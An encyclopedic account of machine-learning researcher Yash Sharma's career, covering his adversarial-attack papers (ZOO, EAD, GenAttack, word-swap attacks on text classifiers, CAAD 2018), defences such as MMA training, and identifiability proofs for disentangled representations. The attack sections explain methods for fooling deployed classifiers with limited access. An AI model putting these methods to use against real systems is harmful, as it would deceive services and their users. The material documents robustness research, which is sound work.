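# The research career of Yash Sharma

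## Yash Sharma's education, posts and current role

Yash Sharma is a machine-learning researcher who studies how neural networks fail and when people can rely on them. He started in 2017, as an engineering student in New York, by building attacks that make image classifiers give wrong answers. At the University of Tübingen in Germany, where he earned his doctorate, he and his colleagues used proofs and experiments to work out what networks learn from unlabelled data. His more recent papers trace the abilities of image-and-text models back to their training data. As of 16 June 2026, he was Head of AI Research at Neurometric AI, according to the episode notes of the company's *Token Engineering* podcast.

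Neurometric is a New York start-up whose customers run software that calls language models many times per task. Its product sends each call to the cheapest model that performs well enough and trains a small language model when no existing one is suitable, as its chief executive, Rob May, explained in AlleyWatch's *Neurometric Raises $4M to Build the Infrastructure Layer* (2026).

Sharma probably joined Neurometric in the winter of 2025–26. The company has not given a date, but he appeared on its podcast as an outside guest on 5 November 2025, to talk about generalization, and was co-hosting it with Neurometric's Calvin Cooper by 9 March 2026. In the June 2026 episode, he and Cooper discussed a Fastino Labs paper on Pioneer Agent, a system that uses the language model Claude Sonnet to do an engineer's job of preparing data for a small model, diagnosing its failures in use and improving it.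 The episode notes compare this with Neurometric's own approach, which gives some idea of his work, but they do not describe his duties.

### The basic ideas, with a teapot

A computer represents a colour photograph as a grid of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. A neural-network classifier is a program that uses these numbers to score each label on a fixed list (such as "teapot", "cup" and "vase") and outputs the label with the highest score. The network learns how to score labels through training, which adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until it gives the right label for most of a large set of labelled photographs.

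Suppose someone changes every pixel value in the photograph by an amount too small for the eye to notice. If the changes are random, the network usually outputs the same label. If each pixel is instead changed in the direction that lowers the teapot score, the network may output "vase". The altered photograph is an adversarial example. If x is the photograph and f is the classifier, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while keeping δ small enough that a person still sees a teapot. The attacker can, for example, limit the largest change to any single value or the sum of all the changes. This choice of limit is central to some of Sharma's early papers. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct answers on such inputs.

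Between the pixels and the label, the network computes a list of numbers called the representation, often a few hundred or a few thousand long. The last step from representation to label is usually simple, little more than a weighted sum, so most of the computation goes into producing the representation. Engineers like to reuse it in other programs, where it might help find where the teapot stands or which way the spout points. This works only if the representation still contains that information, and training that rewards only the correct label can discard the teapot's position.

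Factors of variation are the properties of a picture that can change, such as position, rotation, colour and the kind of object. In his dissertation, *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice*, Sharma (2024) illustrates them with computer-rendered teapots, changing one factor at a time. A representation is disentangled if each factor can be read off separately, say the horizontal position from one number and the colour from another. Sharma gives the self-driving car as an example of where this is useful, because it has to locate an object as well as identify it.

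Generalization means performing well on inputs that differ from the training data. Suppose a network is trained on photographs of white teapots on tables and red cups on shelves. A different white teapot on a different table is an easy test. A red teapot on a shelf is harder, because the training photographs include red things, teapots and shelves, but never all three together. Handling new combinations of familiar elements is called compositional generalization.

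The Brendel Lab, the Tübingen group led by Sharma's doctoral supervisor, traces both adversarial examples and ordinary failures to generalize back to one cause, though researchers often treat them as separate problems. The lab calls this cause shortcut learning, in which a network learns whatever statistical pattern is enough for the task and misses the underlying structure. For example, if every teapot in the training set stands on a table, the table is a good clue, but that clue fails when a teapot is on a shelf.

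### New York, Cornell and Borealis AI

Sharma earned bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering at the Cooper Union, a college in New York. His site still lists his coursework, which is more varied than his later publications. For a deep-learning class in 2017, he and Eli Friedman trained a program to play the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee with a human-like reaction delay. In another project for that class, closer to his later research, he and Sahil Patel trained a network on unlabelled images and showed that the features it learned could help when labels are expensive. For his senior project, he and Vishnu Kaimal built a vehicle that could navigate a map of roads on its own.

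Sam Keene advised Sharma's 2018 master's thesis, *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in Limited Access Settings*. "Limited access" means the attacker cannot freely inspect the network under attack. Sharma had already begun publishing on the subject in August 2017, when his first paper, written with Pin-Yu Chen and three others, came out.

He also spent time at IBM Research. This is mentioned on his site and on *Yash Sharma, MPI-IS*, Imbue's page for a podcast interview he gave as a doctoral student, but neither gives dates or describes his work there. His site seems to list his posts from latest to earliest and puts IBM last, which would make it his first. He may have been there when he wrote his four papers with Chen in 2017 and 2018.

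The evidence for Sharma's visiting post at Cornell is thinner. The speaker biographies for *Practical adversarial attacks against challenging models environments* (Alzantot and Sharma, 2018), a talk at a security contest, describe him as a visiting scientist at Cornell and a recent graduate. Neither his own site nor Imbue's page mentions Cornell. His co-speaker, Moustafa Alzantot, was then a doctoral candidate in computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles. The two of them and Tien-Dung Le won CAAD 2018, a competition in attacking and defending classifiers. Sharma's biography also mentions his interest in "more principled solutions for resolving the robustness problem", an early sign that he did not intend to keep building attacks indefinitely.

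Sharma's next post seems to have been at Borealis AI, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, judging by the order on his site, which again gives no dates. Two papers with Gavin Weiguang Ding, first posted in December 2018 and early 2019, probably come from this period. One proposes a training method that makes classifiers harder to attack, so by then he was also working on defence.

### The doctorate in Tübingen

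Neither the dissertation nor the university's catalogue gives a starting date for the doctorate. Sharma had very likely begun by early 2020, and perhaps in 2019, because three papers with researchers in Tübingen appeared in June and July 2020 and such work takes months. The university's catalogue entry for *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice* dates the oral examination to 16 September 2024 and publication to 8 September 2025. That year's gap explains why Neurometric's podcast could describe him in November 2025 as having "recently completed" his PhD.

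Sources name different institutions for Sharma's PhD. According to his site, he defended it "from the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems" after working in Matthias Bethge's lab under Wieland Brendel. Neurometric's podcast places the PhD at the Max Planck Institute, and the dissertation's title page lists the University of Tübingen.

These descriptions are consistent. The university's faculty of mathematics and natural sciences examined him for the Dr. rer. nat., the German doctorate in the sciences. The research school is one of several doctoral programmes that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists for its students. He did his research in the lab, where the arrangement changed while he was a student.

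Brendel, who took a first degree in physics and a doctorate in computational neuroscience, had come to Tübingen as a postdoctoral researcher in Bethge's group. According to his ELLIS Institute Tübingen biography, he became a team lead at the Tübingen AI Center in 2018 and an Emmy Noether group leader in 2020, under a German Research Foundation scheme that funds independent junior research groups. He moved to the Max Planck Institute as an independent group leader in May 2022 and has been a fellow of the ELLIS Institute, where his group is now based, since September 2023. A team that had formed around Bethge's lab thus became a separate group at a different institution during Sharma's doctorate. Sharma's GitHub account, ysharma1126, partly reflects this change, listing the code for a 2020 disentanglement paper under the Bethge lab's name and the code for a paper first posted in February 2021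 under the Brendel group's.

Brendel was also Sharma's formal supervisor. The university repository lists him as the adviser for Sharma's dissertation, which he examined with Andreas Geiger. In the acknowledgements, Sharma thanks Brendel for "giving me the freedom to explore", and the publication list supports this. The dissertation consists of three papers from 2021 and lists eight others that Sharma left out of it, five of which have neither Brendel nor Bethge as an author.

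He is no longer in the group; the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Robust Machine Learning* page does not list him as a member. He continued to collaborate with Bethge and Brendel after his examination, and both are co-authors of a paper he presented at a workshop in late 2024 and posted in February 2025.

### Industry posts without dates

Sharma's site also lists Google Brain, Meta AI, Amazon, Flagship Pioneering and Entrepreneurs First, but gives no dates, titles or duties for them. Flagship Pioneering is an American firm that founds biotechnology companies, and Entrepreneurs First runs programmes for people who want to start a company but may not yet have a co-founder. Neurometric's podcast notes from November 2025 describe the time at Google Brain, Meta AI and Amazon as "research roles" and omit the other two organisations.

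Imbue's page, which introduces him as a doctoral student, mentions only Borealis AI and IBM Research, so the other five probably came later. If his site lists them in reverse chronological order, Flagship Pioneering and Entrepreneurs First were the most recent before Neurometric.

Some of the papers outside the dissertation may have come out of these stays. Sharma wrote a 2021 paper with Yilun Du, Joshua Tenenbaum and others on learning concepts that a model can recombine, and a 2022 workshop paper with Yi Zhu, Chris Russell and Thomas Brox on learning from video. No Tübingen supervisor is a coauthor of either paper. But the site and the dissertation don't link either one to a particular employer, and Sharma could equally have written them as outside collaborations.

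### Collaborators, and researchers with the same name

At least five other researchers publish as Yash Sharma, with affiliations at the University of Virginia, St. Petersburg Electrotechnical University, the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, the Jaypee Institute of Information Technology and Shizuoka University. The computer-science bibliography dblp uses numbers to distinguish researchers with this name, and lists the one from Tübingen as *Yash Sharma 0001*.

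The dblp entry is more reliable for excluding other people's papers than for finding all of Sharma's. The November 2025 version lacks a 2024 conference paper on answering questions about images, on which Sharma and Naomi Saphra share senior authorship. It also lists only the 2022 preprint of a paper with Laura Fee Nern that was published at NeurIPS in 2023. Sharma's own site lists both conference papers, and the dissertation confirms the NeurIPS one.

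The table groups Sharma's main co-authors by period and lists his institutions, not theirs. Where a post has no date, its placement is inferred from the papers.

| Period | Sharma's institution | Main co-authors | Theme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017–2018 | Cooper Union; IBM Research (undated) | Pin-Yu Chen, Huan Zhang, Jinfeng Yi, Cho-Jui Hsieh | Attacks on image classifiers |
| 2017–2019 | Cooper Union; Cornell (2018) | Moustafa Alzantot, Mani Srivastava, Supriyo Chakraborty | Attacks on image and text classifiers with limited access; competitions |
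| 2018–2020 | Borealis AI (undated) | Gavin Weiguang Ding, Marcus Brubaker, Ruitong Huang | Testing and improving defences |
| 2020–2023 | Tübingen | Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge, Bernhard Schölkopf, Roland Zimmermann, David Klindt, Julius von Kügelgen | Representations and disentanglement |
| 2023–2025 | Tübingen, then after the doctorate | Vishaal Udandarao, Ameya Prabhu, Thaddäus Wiedemer, Naomi Saphra, with Bethge and Brendel | Training data and generalization |

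Before Tübingen, few people co-wrote papers with Sharma in more than one period. Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh are exceptions, having worked with Chen's team and later with Alzantot's on one of the attack papers. Bethge and Brendel appear in both of the last two rows. In his acknowledgements, Sharma credits five people with shaping what he did after the PhD, and three of them (Udandarao, Prabhu and Saphra) are co-authors from the final row.

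## Experiments that attacked image and text classifiers, 2017 to 2019

Sharma's first ten papers, the last of them from March 2019, are all about adversarial examples. Most describe attacks.

If an engineer claims that a classifier withstands every change up to a certain size, one adversarial example within that size disproves the claim. Failed attacks don't prove it, because somebody may invent a better attack, as often happened in these years. Nine defences at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, came with claims of robustness against attackers who could inspect the network, but no mathematical guarantee. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that seven of the nine worked by obscuring the information that attacks relied on. An attacker who did without that information, or recovered it, could get past them.

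Defending classifiers against attacks like those described below is still an unsolved problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) covers ten defended models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The best of them labels 70.69% of images correctly when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a defended model whose accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, falls from 79.1% to 53.1% when the limit is only 4 steps. That model was tested with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is now a widely accepted standard, according to *VanillaBench* (2026).

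### Estimating gradients from the outputs

Most attacks at the time needed the gradient, a list of numbers measuring how quickly a network's scores change as each pixel value rises. Anyone with access to the network's internals can compute it, but a company that offers a classifier online usually keeps those private, so an outsider can only submit images and read the scores. Attackers usually got around this by training a substitute network to imitate the private one and attacking the substitute, but many of the resulting adversarial examples failed on the real target.

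Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did without the substitute. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM and Huan Zhang led the work, with Sharma as the third of five authors. They estimated the private network's gradient from its scores, one pixel value at a time:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Here f measures how far the attack is from success and no longer stands for the classifier. The attacker calculates it from the scores. The term heᵢ changes value number i by h and leaves the rest alone, and h was 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose f is 2.0003 after the value goes up and 2.0007 after it goes down. The estimate is then −0.0004 / 0.0002 = −2, so raising that value brings the attack closer to success.

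Each estimate takes two queries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with larger inputs, one gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore picks 128 values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate the gradient for those values, and updates them immediately. On large images, it also starts with a coarse 32 by 32 pattern of changes and stretches it over the whole image, which leaves far fewer values to search. The estimates are rough, but knowing whether to raise or lower each value is often enough for an attack to succeed.

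On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, ZOO forced a label of the attackers' choice in 98.9% of attempts, and on CIFAR-10 in 96.8%. The better of two substitute-network attacks succeeded in 26.74% and 11.48% of attempts, respectively. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues got Inception-v3 to mislabel 88.9% of 150 photographs, taking about 20 minutes on each. Forcing a chosen label was much harder there, and they demonstrated it on a single photograph, of a bagel, which the network then classified as a grand piano. That took 15,227 steps of 256 queries each, or about 3.9 million queries.

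### Sparse changes and the choice of limit

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, turned to a different question, which was how to measure the size of a change. Chen and Sharma contributed equally to this paper, and a note in it says that Sharma did the work as an intern at IBM, which places him there in 2017. The strongest attack of the time, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, kept the sum of the squared changes small. EAD adds a second penalty:

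minimise c·f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

In this formula, x₀ is the original image, x is the altered image, and t is the label the attacker wants. The L1 penalty, ‖x − x₀‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes, and the last term is the sum of their squares. The weights c and β set the balance between the terms, and with β = 0 the formula becomes Carlini and Wagner's.

The L1 penalty makes the changes sparse, so most values stay exactly as they were. One change of 0.3 and nine changes of 0.1 both have squares that add up to 0.09, so the older attack penalizes them equally, but the L1 penalty is 0.3 for the first and 0.9 for the second. After each step, the algorithm resets every value that is within β of the original and moves the others back toward the original by β. If β is 0.01, a value that has drifted from 0.500 to 0.507 returns to 0.500, and one that has reached 0.530 goes back to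 0.520.

EAD and Carlini and Wagner's attack both succeeded on every test image in all three datasets. On ImageNet, the version of EAD tuned for the smallest L1 size reduced the average sum of changes from 232.2 with Carlini and Wagner's attack to 40.9, but the largest single change grew from 0.03 to 0.29. EAD's examples also fooled other networks more often. Chen and colleagues made MNIST examples on an undefended network and tested them on one with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own confidence scores. EAD's examples fooled it almost 99% of the time, compared with almost 88% for Carlini and Wagner's. EAD has stayed in use longer than that defence, and *Auto-ART* still uses EAD as its L1 attack.

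In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) tested a stronger defence, the Madry Lab's MNIST classifier. The lab had used adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, to protect the classifier against changes of up to 0.3 to any pixel (an L-infinity limit). It invited others to attack the model under the same limit. Sharma and Chen dropped the limit and used examples made on three undefended networks. When they aimed for a particular wrong label, EAD succeeded 98.5% of the time, Carlini and Wagner's attack 92.9%, and PGD, the attack used to train the model, 68.5%. When any wrong label would do, PGD succeeded as often as EAD, but its total change to the image was several times as large.

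The experiment casts doubt on the limit of 0.3 itself. It did not break the Madry Lab's claim, since the lab had trained its model only for changes up to that size. EAD could turn a few pixels from black to white and leave a clean-looking digit, while PGD covered the whole image with visible noise even at 0.3. Sharma and Chen supported this with sample images but did not test it on viewers. They also found that raising the limit did not solve the problem. When they retrained the model with a limit of 0.4, its accuracy fell to 11.35%, about the same as guessing. dblp lists one more paper by the pair, from March 2018, on bypassing a defence called feature squeezing.

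### Evolutionary search on images and sentences

ZOO was obviously inefficient, so Sharma worked with Moustafa Alzantot, Mani Srivastava and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, on GenAttack, which uses a genetic algorithm instead of estimating a gradient. It starts with six copies of the image, each with different random noise, and queries the network to see how highly it scores the target label for each copy. The best copy survives unchanged. The algorithm then breeds five new ones, choosing better copies more often as parents and taking each pixel value from one parent or the other. It adds a little noise to the new copies, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats the process until the network outputs the target label.

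The table gives the results for forced labels. The medians count successful attacks only.

| Dataset | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 98% | 2,118,222 | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 | 96.5% | 804 |
| ImageNet | 18% | 2,611,456 | 100% | 11,081 |

The gap is very large, but the comparison probably overstates GenAttack's advantage. ZOO repeats its whole search up to nine times to find the best weight c, while GenAttack stops at its first success. One round of ZOO on CIFAR-10 takes about 256,000 queries, so its median of two million must include several rounds. On ImageNet, GenAttack used 11,081 queries, modestly fewer than the 13,099 and 14,737 used by two newer methods that estimated gradients more efficiently.

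GenAttack's more important advantage was against defences that obscure gradients, because it doesn't use gradients. Some defences compress each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which obscures the gradient. GenAttack still succeeded on 89% of ImageNet photographs and ZOO on none, although Alzantot and colleagues allowed GenAttack changes three times as large as in the table.

The same kind of search works on text, where gradients are of little direct use because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot and Sharma, who contributed equally, and their colleagues attacked two classifiers by swapping words. Their program picks a word and looks up its eight nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors adjusted so that neighbours tend to be synonyms. A language model narrows these to the four that best fit the sentence. The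 program then inserts the one that most raises the target label's score, and breeds the altered texts as GenAttack breeds images.

The first classifier labeled film reviews as positive or negative. The attack flipped its label on 97% of 1,000 reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. One scathing review was labeled positive after the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", replaced "kids" with "youngsters", and made one other substitution. The second classifier predicted whether one sentence follows from another. These sentences average only nine words, so the attack had fewer words it could replace, and its success rate was 70%.

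Swapping a word can change a text's meaning, and then the classifier should change its answer. To check for this, the team showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. This is good evidence that the reviews kept their overall sentiment, but weaker evidence that nobody would notice the changes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), the volunteers rated the altered and original reviews 2.23 on average, which is near the middle. The team did not run this check on the sentence pairs, and the one printed example replaces "runner" with "racer", which arguably changes the meaning. The team also tried adversarial training on 1,000 altered reviews. The retrained classifier got nearly all of those right but was no harder to fool with new ones.

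### The CAAD 2018 competition

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) ran teams' attack and defence programs against each other, so attackers could not choose their targets as they had in the experiments above. Its rules were nearly the same as those of a contest that Google Brain set up in 2017 at the conference now called NeurIPS. In one attack track, programs had to make the classifier give any wrong label, and in the other, a specified one. Each colour value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, twice the 2017 maximum, but a program had only one second per image instead of five.

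Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe how they dealt with the time limit. They first entered a shortened version of the 2017 winning attack in a trial round and came seventh. For the any-label track they then switched to a network already trained to produce adversarial changes, so the slow training didn't count towards the time limit. They seem to have reused a network from a 2017 entry. It worked within 16 steps, and they doubled its changes. In their own tests this fooled the winning defence of 2017 on every image.

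The other track was difficult because attacks transferred poorly between networks. Even the 2017 winner could force a chosen label only on networks it had been prepared for. The team blurred the gradient at each step with a standard smoothing filter, which raised the success rate on a network outside the attack's training set from 0.12% to 29.6%. Randomly resizing the image as well raised it to 45.9%. The team could not explain why blurring helped so much.

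Their defence illustrates why surviving a contest proves little. It removed the fine detail in each colour value, added noise and passed the image to adversarially trained networks. The team knew that their own any-label attack usually made classifiers label images "jigsaw puzzle", so they made the defence use its second choice whenever that label came first. Accuracy against their own attack rose from 23.8% to 42.0%, but that gain does not measure how well the defence resists other teams' attacks.

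The team, ysharma1126, came first in both attack tracks and third in defence. Nearly a hundred teams took part, according to the organiser, GeekPwn (2018). The headline of its release gives the winners' prize as $38,000, which equals the listed prizes for two first places and one third place ($16,000 + $16,000 + $6,000). The text of the release describes the $38,000 as an extra award, almost certainly by mistake, because the listed prizes for all three tracks already add up to $99,000 of the $100,000 total.

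In 2018, Sharma and Alzantot spoke at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In the speaker biography, they describe Sharma's research as attacks in "limited access settings and challenging domains", a fair summary of GenAttack and the text attack. They also mention an interest in the practical obstacles to artificial general intelligence.

### Low frequencies and margins at Borealis AI

By November 2018, Sharma was a research intern at Borealis AI, according to GeekPwn. There he returned to the question of why blurring had improved the attack, which the competition had left open. Blurring removes high frequencies, the fine grain of an image, and leaves low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark. It also reduces the number of possibilities the attack has to search, and either effect could have explained the improvement.

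In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) separated the effect of using low frequencies from the effect of searching a smaller space. They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, and allowed the attack to use only some of the waves. In one setting they kept about 18% of the waves, chosen from the low, middle or high frequencies or at random. The search space was the same size each time, but only the low frequencies improved the attack. They helped only against defended models, which were about as vulnerable to low-frequency changes as undefended ones. The image-cleaning step that won the 2017 defence contest added no protection against these changes.

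Adversarial training on ImageNet had mostly taught models to resist high-frequency noise. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether low-frequency noise is harder to defend against or had rarely been included in training. The finding did not hold on CIFAR-10, whose images are too small to contain a wide range of frequencies, and restricting attacks to low frequencies made them weaker there. The changes were also visible at an L-infinity limit of 16 out of 255, which researchers had assumed would hide them, so the limit was again a poor guide to what people see.

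Sharma had already worked on defence with Li and Bradshaw. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) studied classifiers that model what the images of each class look like, instead of only learning to tell classes apart. The low-frequency paper lists this approach among the defences that had not scaled to ImageNet.

His other defence paper from this period, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, deals with a choice that ordinary adversarial training forces on the engineer, who must pick one perturbation size ε for all images. Some images are ambiguous and others are clear, so no single size suits them all. The paper works instead with each image's margin, the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong:

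d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the classifier's label for x + δ is not y

The team proved that training with a fixed ε raises a lower bound on the margin when ε is smaller than the margin. When ε is larger, training raises only an upper bound, and the margin may shrink. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training does not require choosing a fixed ε. For each image that the network labels correctly, the program searches for roughly the smallest change that causes an error and trains the network to give the right label at that point. This enlarges the margin, and the next search starts from the new distance. Once an image's margin reaches a preset ceiling, the program stops enlarging it. Images that the network gets wrong receive ordinary training.

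On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training with ε at 24 steps out of 255 reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 10.90%, about the level of guessing. MMA with its ceiling at 32 steps scored 84.36% on unaltered images and 47.18% under attacks of 8 steps. Ordinary training at 8 steps reached 46.47% under the same attacks, so MMA offered almost no benefit if the attack size was known in advance to be 8. It helped more against larger attacks, scoring 18.91% at 16 steps, compared with 12.33% for the ordinary model trained at 8. TRADES, a rival method, was better than MMA up to 12 steps, with 52.92% at 8, and slightly worse from 16 to 28. Ding and colleagues recommended MMA when the size of the attack is unknown, and suggested combining it with TRADES.

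## Proofs about what neural networks learn, from the Tübingen doctorate

Sharma arrived in Tübingen with ten papers on adversarial examples and chose to work on something else. He discussed the decision in 2021 on *Generally Intelligent*, Imbue's podcast. Imbue's episode notes describe the decision as a choice between exploiting what a researcher already knows and exploring the wider field. He said that doctoral programmes increasingly expect applicants to have experience in their planned specialty, which encourages them to stay with it.

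Sharma said that academics cannot train models on the scale of Google or Facebook, so it is hard to see how they can contribute to research at that scale. He was more hopeful about formal problems, because researchers can make progress on them without large models.

He and his colleagues studied formally when a network can learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled images. An identifiability proof shows that, under stated assumptions, a particular method recovers the true factors up to simple changes such as reordering.

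### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues had proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that learning disentangled representations without supervision is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

Suppose a program draws teapots from two numbers, z₁ for horizontal position and z₂ for size, and picks each independently from the same bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Plotted against each other, the picks form a round cloud, which looks the same after a turn of 45 degrees. The turned coordinates are

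u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

and these are also independent Gaussians. A second program could start from u₁ and u₂, convert them back into position and size, and draw exactly the same pictures equally often. In that program, changing either number moves the teapot and resizes it. A network that sees only the pictures cannot tell which program drew them, so it has no reason to prefer z to u.

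The theorem also covers other distributions, including ones whose cloud is not round, because more complicated transformations can replace the rotation. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that collecting more pictures does not help, since the two programs would still produce identical data.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. But under the theorem, real data could still have structure that rules out the mixed-up version. All three papers in Sharma's dissertation look for that structure in pairs of related images, and Locatello co-wrote one of them.

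### Small steps and sudden jumps in video

In Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, the pairs are neighbouring video frames. David Klindt, Lukas Schott and Sharma contributed equally. The team measured how the position and size of objects changed in more than 300,000 transitions, taken from YouTube clips and from footage recorded for self-driving research. Most changes were tiny and a few were large. The paper models this as

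p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) ∝ exp(−λ Σᵢ |zₜ,ᵢ − zₜ₋₁,ᵢ|^α)

where zₜ is the list of factors at time t, λ sets the typical size of a change, and α sets the shape of the distribution. With α = 2 the changes are Gaussian. Smaller values mean sparser changes, and the videos fitted a value of about 0.5.

Sparsity removes the ambiguity in the teapot example. Suppose the teapot moves sideways by 1 and keeps its size. The change is (1, 0) in the true coordinates and about (0.71, 0.71) in the turned ones. The squares add up to 1 either way, so both are equally likely under a Gaussian model (α = 2). With α = 1, the likelihood depends on the sum of absolute values, as the L1 penalty in EAD does. That sum is 1 for the true coordinates and 1.41 for the turned ones, so the true coordinates fit better.

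The general theorem assumes that the factors are independent, each has a Gaussian distribution at any one moment, α is below 2, and different factor values always produce different images. If a learned model of this form, with the same λ and α, exactly reproduces the distribution of image pairs, its factors are the true ones up to reordering and changes of sign.

To test this, the team built SlowVAE, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Its training favours sparse changes in those numbers between the two images of a pair. The table compares it with two earlier methods that also train on pairs. The score is the average correlation between each true factor and the number matched to it in the representation, so 100 is perfect.

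| Test data | SlowVAE | Ada-GVAE | PCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple shapes, sparse changes | 69.8 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| Simple shapes, uniformly random changes | 58.8 | 46.0 | 41.6 |
| Simple shapes, changes copied from YouTube | 49.1 | 48.4 | 51.7 |
| Pedestrian outlines, frames 0.05 s apart | 66.1 | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Pedestrian outlines, frames 0.15 s apart | 79.6 | 67.6 | 58.5 |

SlowVAE did best on the outlines, with a clear lead at the longer gap. The outlines were the closest any of these tests came to real video, but they are still very different from it because they have only three estimated factors (height in the frame, sideways position and size). On shapes that moved as objects do on YouTube, the three methods were about equal.

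Klindt and colleagues partly blamed the scoring. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn but is labeled as having a different angle. In the interview, Sharma made the related argument that a single number cannot represent a rotation in three dimensions, although a common definition of disentanglement requires this.

The videos also violated some of the theorem's assumptions. Position and size often changed together, and when one object hides another, the image no longer determines every factor.

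### Contrastive learning as running the renderer backwards

SlowVAE was a new method, whereas Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, analysed one that many engineers already used. Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning. It takes two altered copies of an image and trains the network to give them similar representations, while pushing the representations of other images away. The usual loss, called InfoNCE, is

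loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the two copies' representations, each s₋ is the similarity to some other image, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the network can easily pick out the matching copy from the other images.

The proof assumes that the true factors are spread evenly over a sphere. It also assumes that the second copy's factors lie near the first's and are equally likely to differ in any direction. It then has three steps:

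1. With unlimited comparison images, the loss measures how far the network's implied distribution of pairs is from the true one.
2. A network that minimizes the loss must match the true distribution, and to do so it has to preserve the angles between factor lists.
3. Only rotations and reflections of the sphere preserve all those angles, so the representation equals the true factors up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

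In effect, the network has learned to reverse the process that made the images. Because a rotation remains, one factor may still be spread over several numbers, but a weighted sum of them can recover it. A second theorem rules out the rotation if the factors fill a box, their changes follow a suitable distribution (such as the sparse one in the video paper), and the loss uses the matching distance.

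On artificial data with ten factors, a weighted sum of the learned numbers explained 99.4% of the variation in the true factors, and at least 98.1% in 11 settings that violated an assumption. Recovering each factor separately was harder, and the score for this fell to between 44% and 60% when the team violated the assumptions about both the space and the distribution of changes. On the pedestrian outlines, contrastive learning with sparse changes scored 77.1 at the shorter gap, compared with 66.1 for SlowVAE, and the two methods scored about the same at the longer gap.

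The team also made 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered pictures of a teapot with ten known factors, including position, rotation, colour and lighting. Contrastive learning recovered 96.7% of the variation in these factors when the image pairs matched the theory's assumptions. This fell to 65.7% when the network had to place its output on a sphere, as most contrastive methods do, even though the factors filled a box, and to 45.5% when the pairs came from ordinary image alterations.

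According to the abstract, the findings hold even when the data severely violates the assumptions. The results on artificial data support this claim, but the teapot test closest to normal practice does not.

According to the paper, Brendel started the project and derived the theory with Roland Zimmermann and Steffen Schneider, while Zimmermann and Sharma wrote the code and ran the experiments. Sharma also gave feedback on 3DIdent, which Zimmermann created.

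### What a network keeps when the training images change colour

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) started from the alterations themselves, called augmentations. Typical ones are cropping, flipping and recolouring. Julius von Kügelgen, Sharma and Luigi Gresele share first authorship.

The paper divides the factors into content c, which is the same in both copies, and style s, which may change. An image is x = f(c, s) and its altered copy is x̃ = f(c, s̃). Unlike the video paper, this one lets factors depend on one another, and content may influence style. The main theorem concerns a network g that minimizes

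E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average squared difference between the two representations. H is entropy, which measures how widely the representations of all images are spread out. InfoNCE approximates this objective when there are many comparison images.

If the augmentation recolours each training image at random, one copy might show a red teapot and the other a green one. Any number in the representation that depended on hue would differ between the copies and raise the first term. A number that depends only on class is the same for both copies, and including it raises the entropy by helping to separate teapots from hares. The best network therefore represents class but not hue.

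Under the theorem, the representation will contain all the content and none of the style if every style factor has some chance of changing, the image determines all the factors, and the representation has exactly as many numbers as there are content factors. The theorem does not guarantee disentanglement, because the content factors may still be mixed together.

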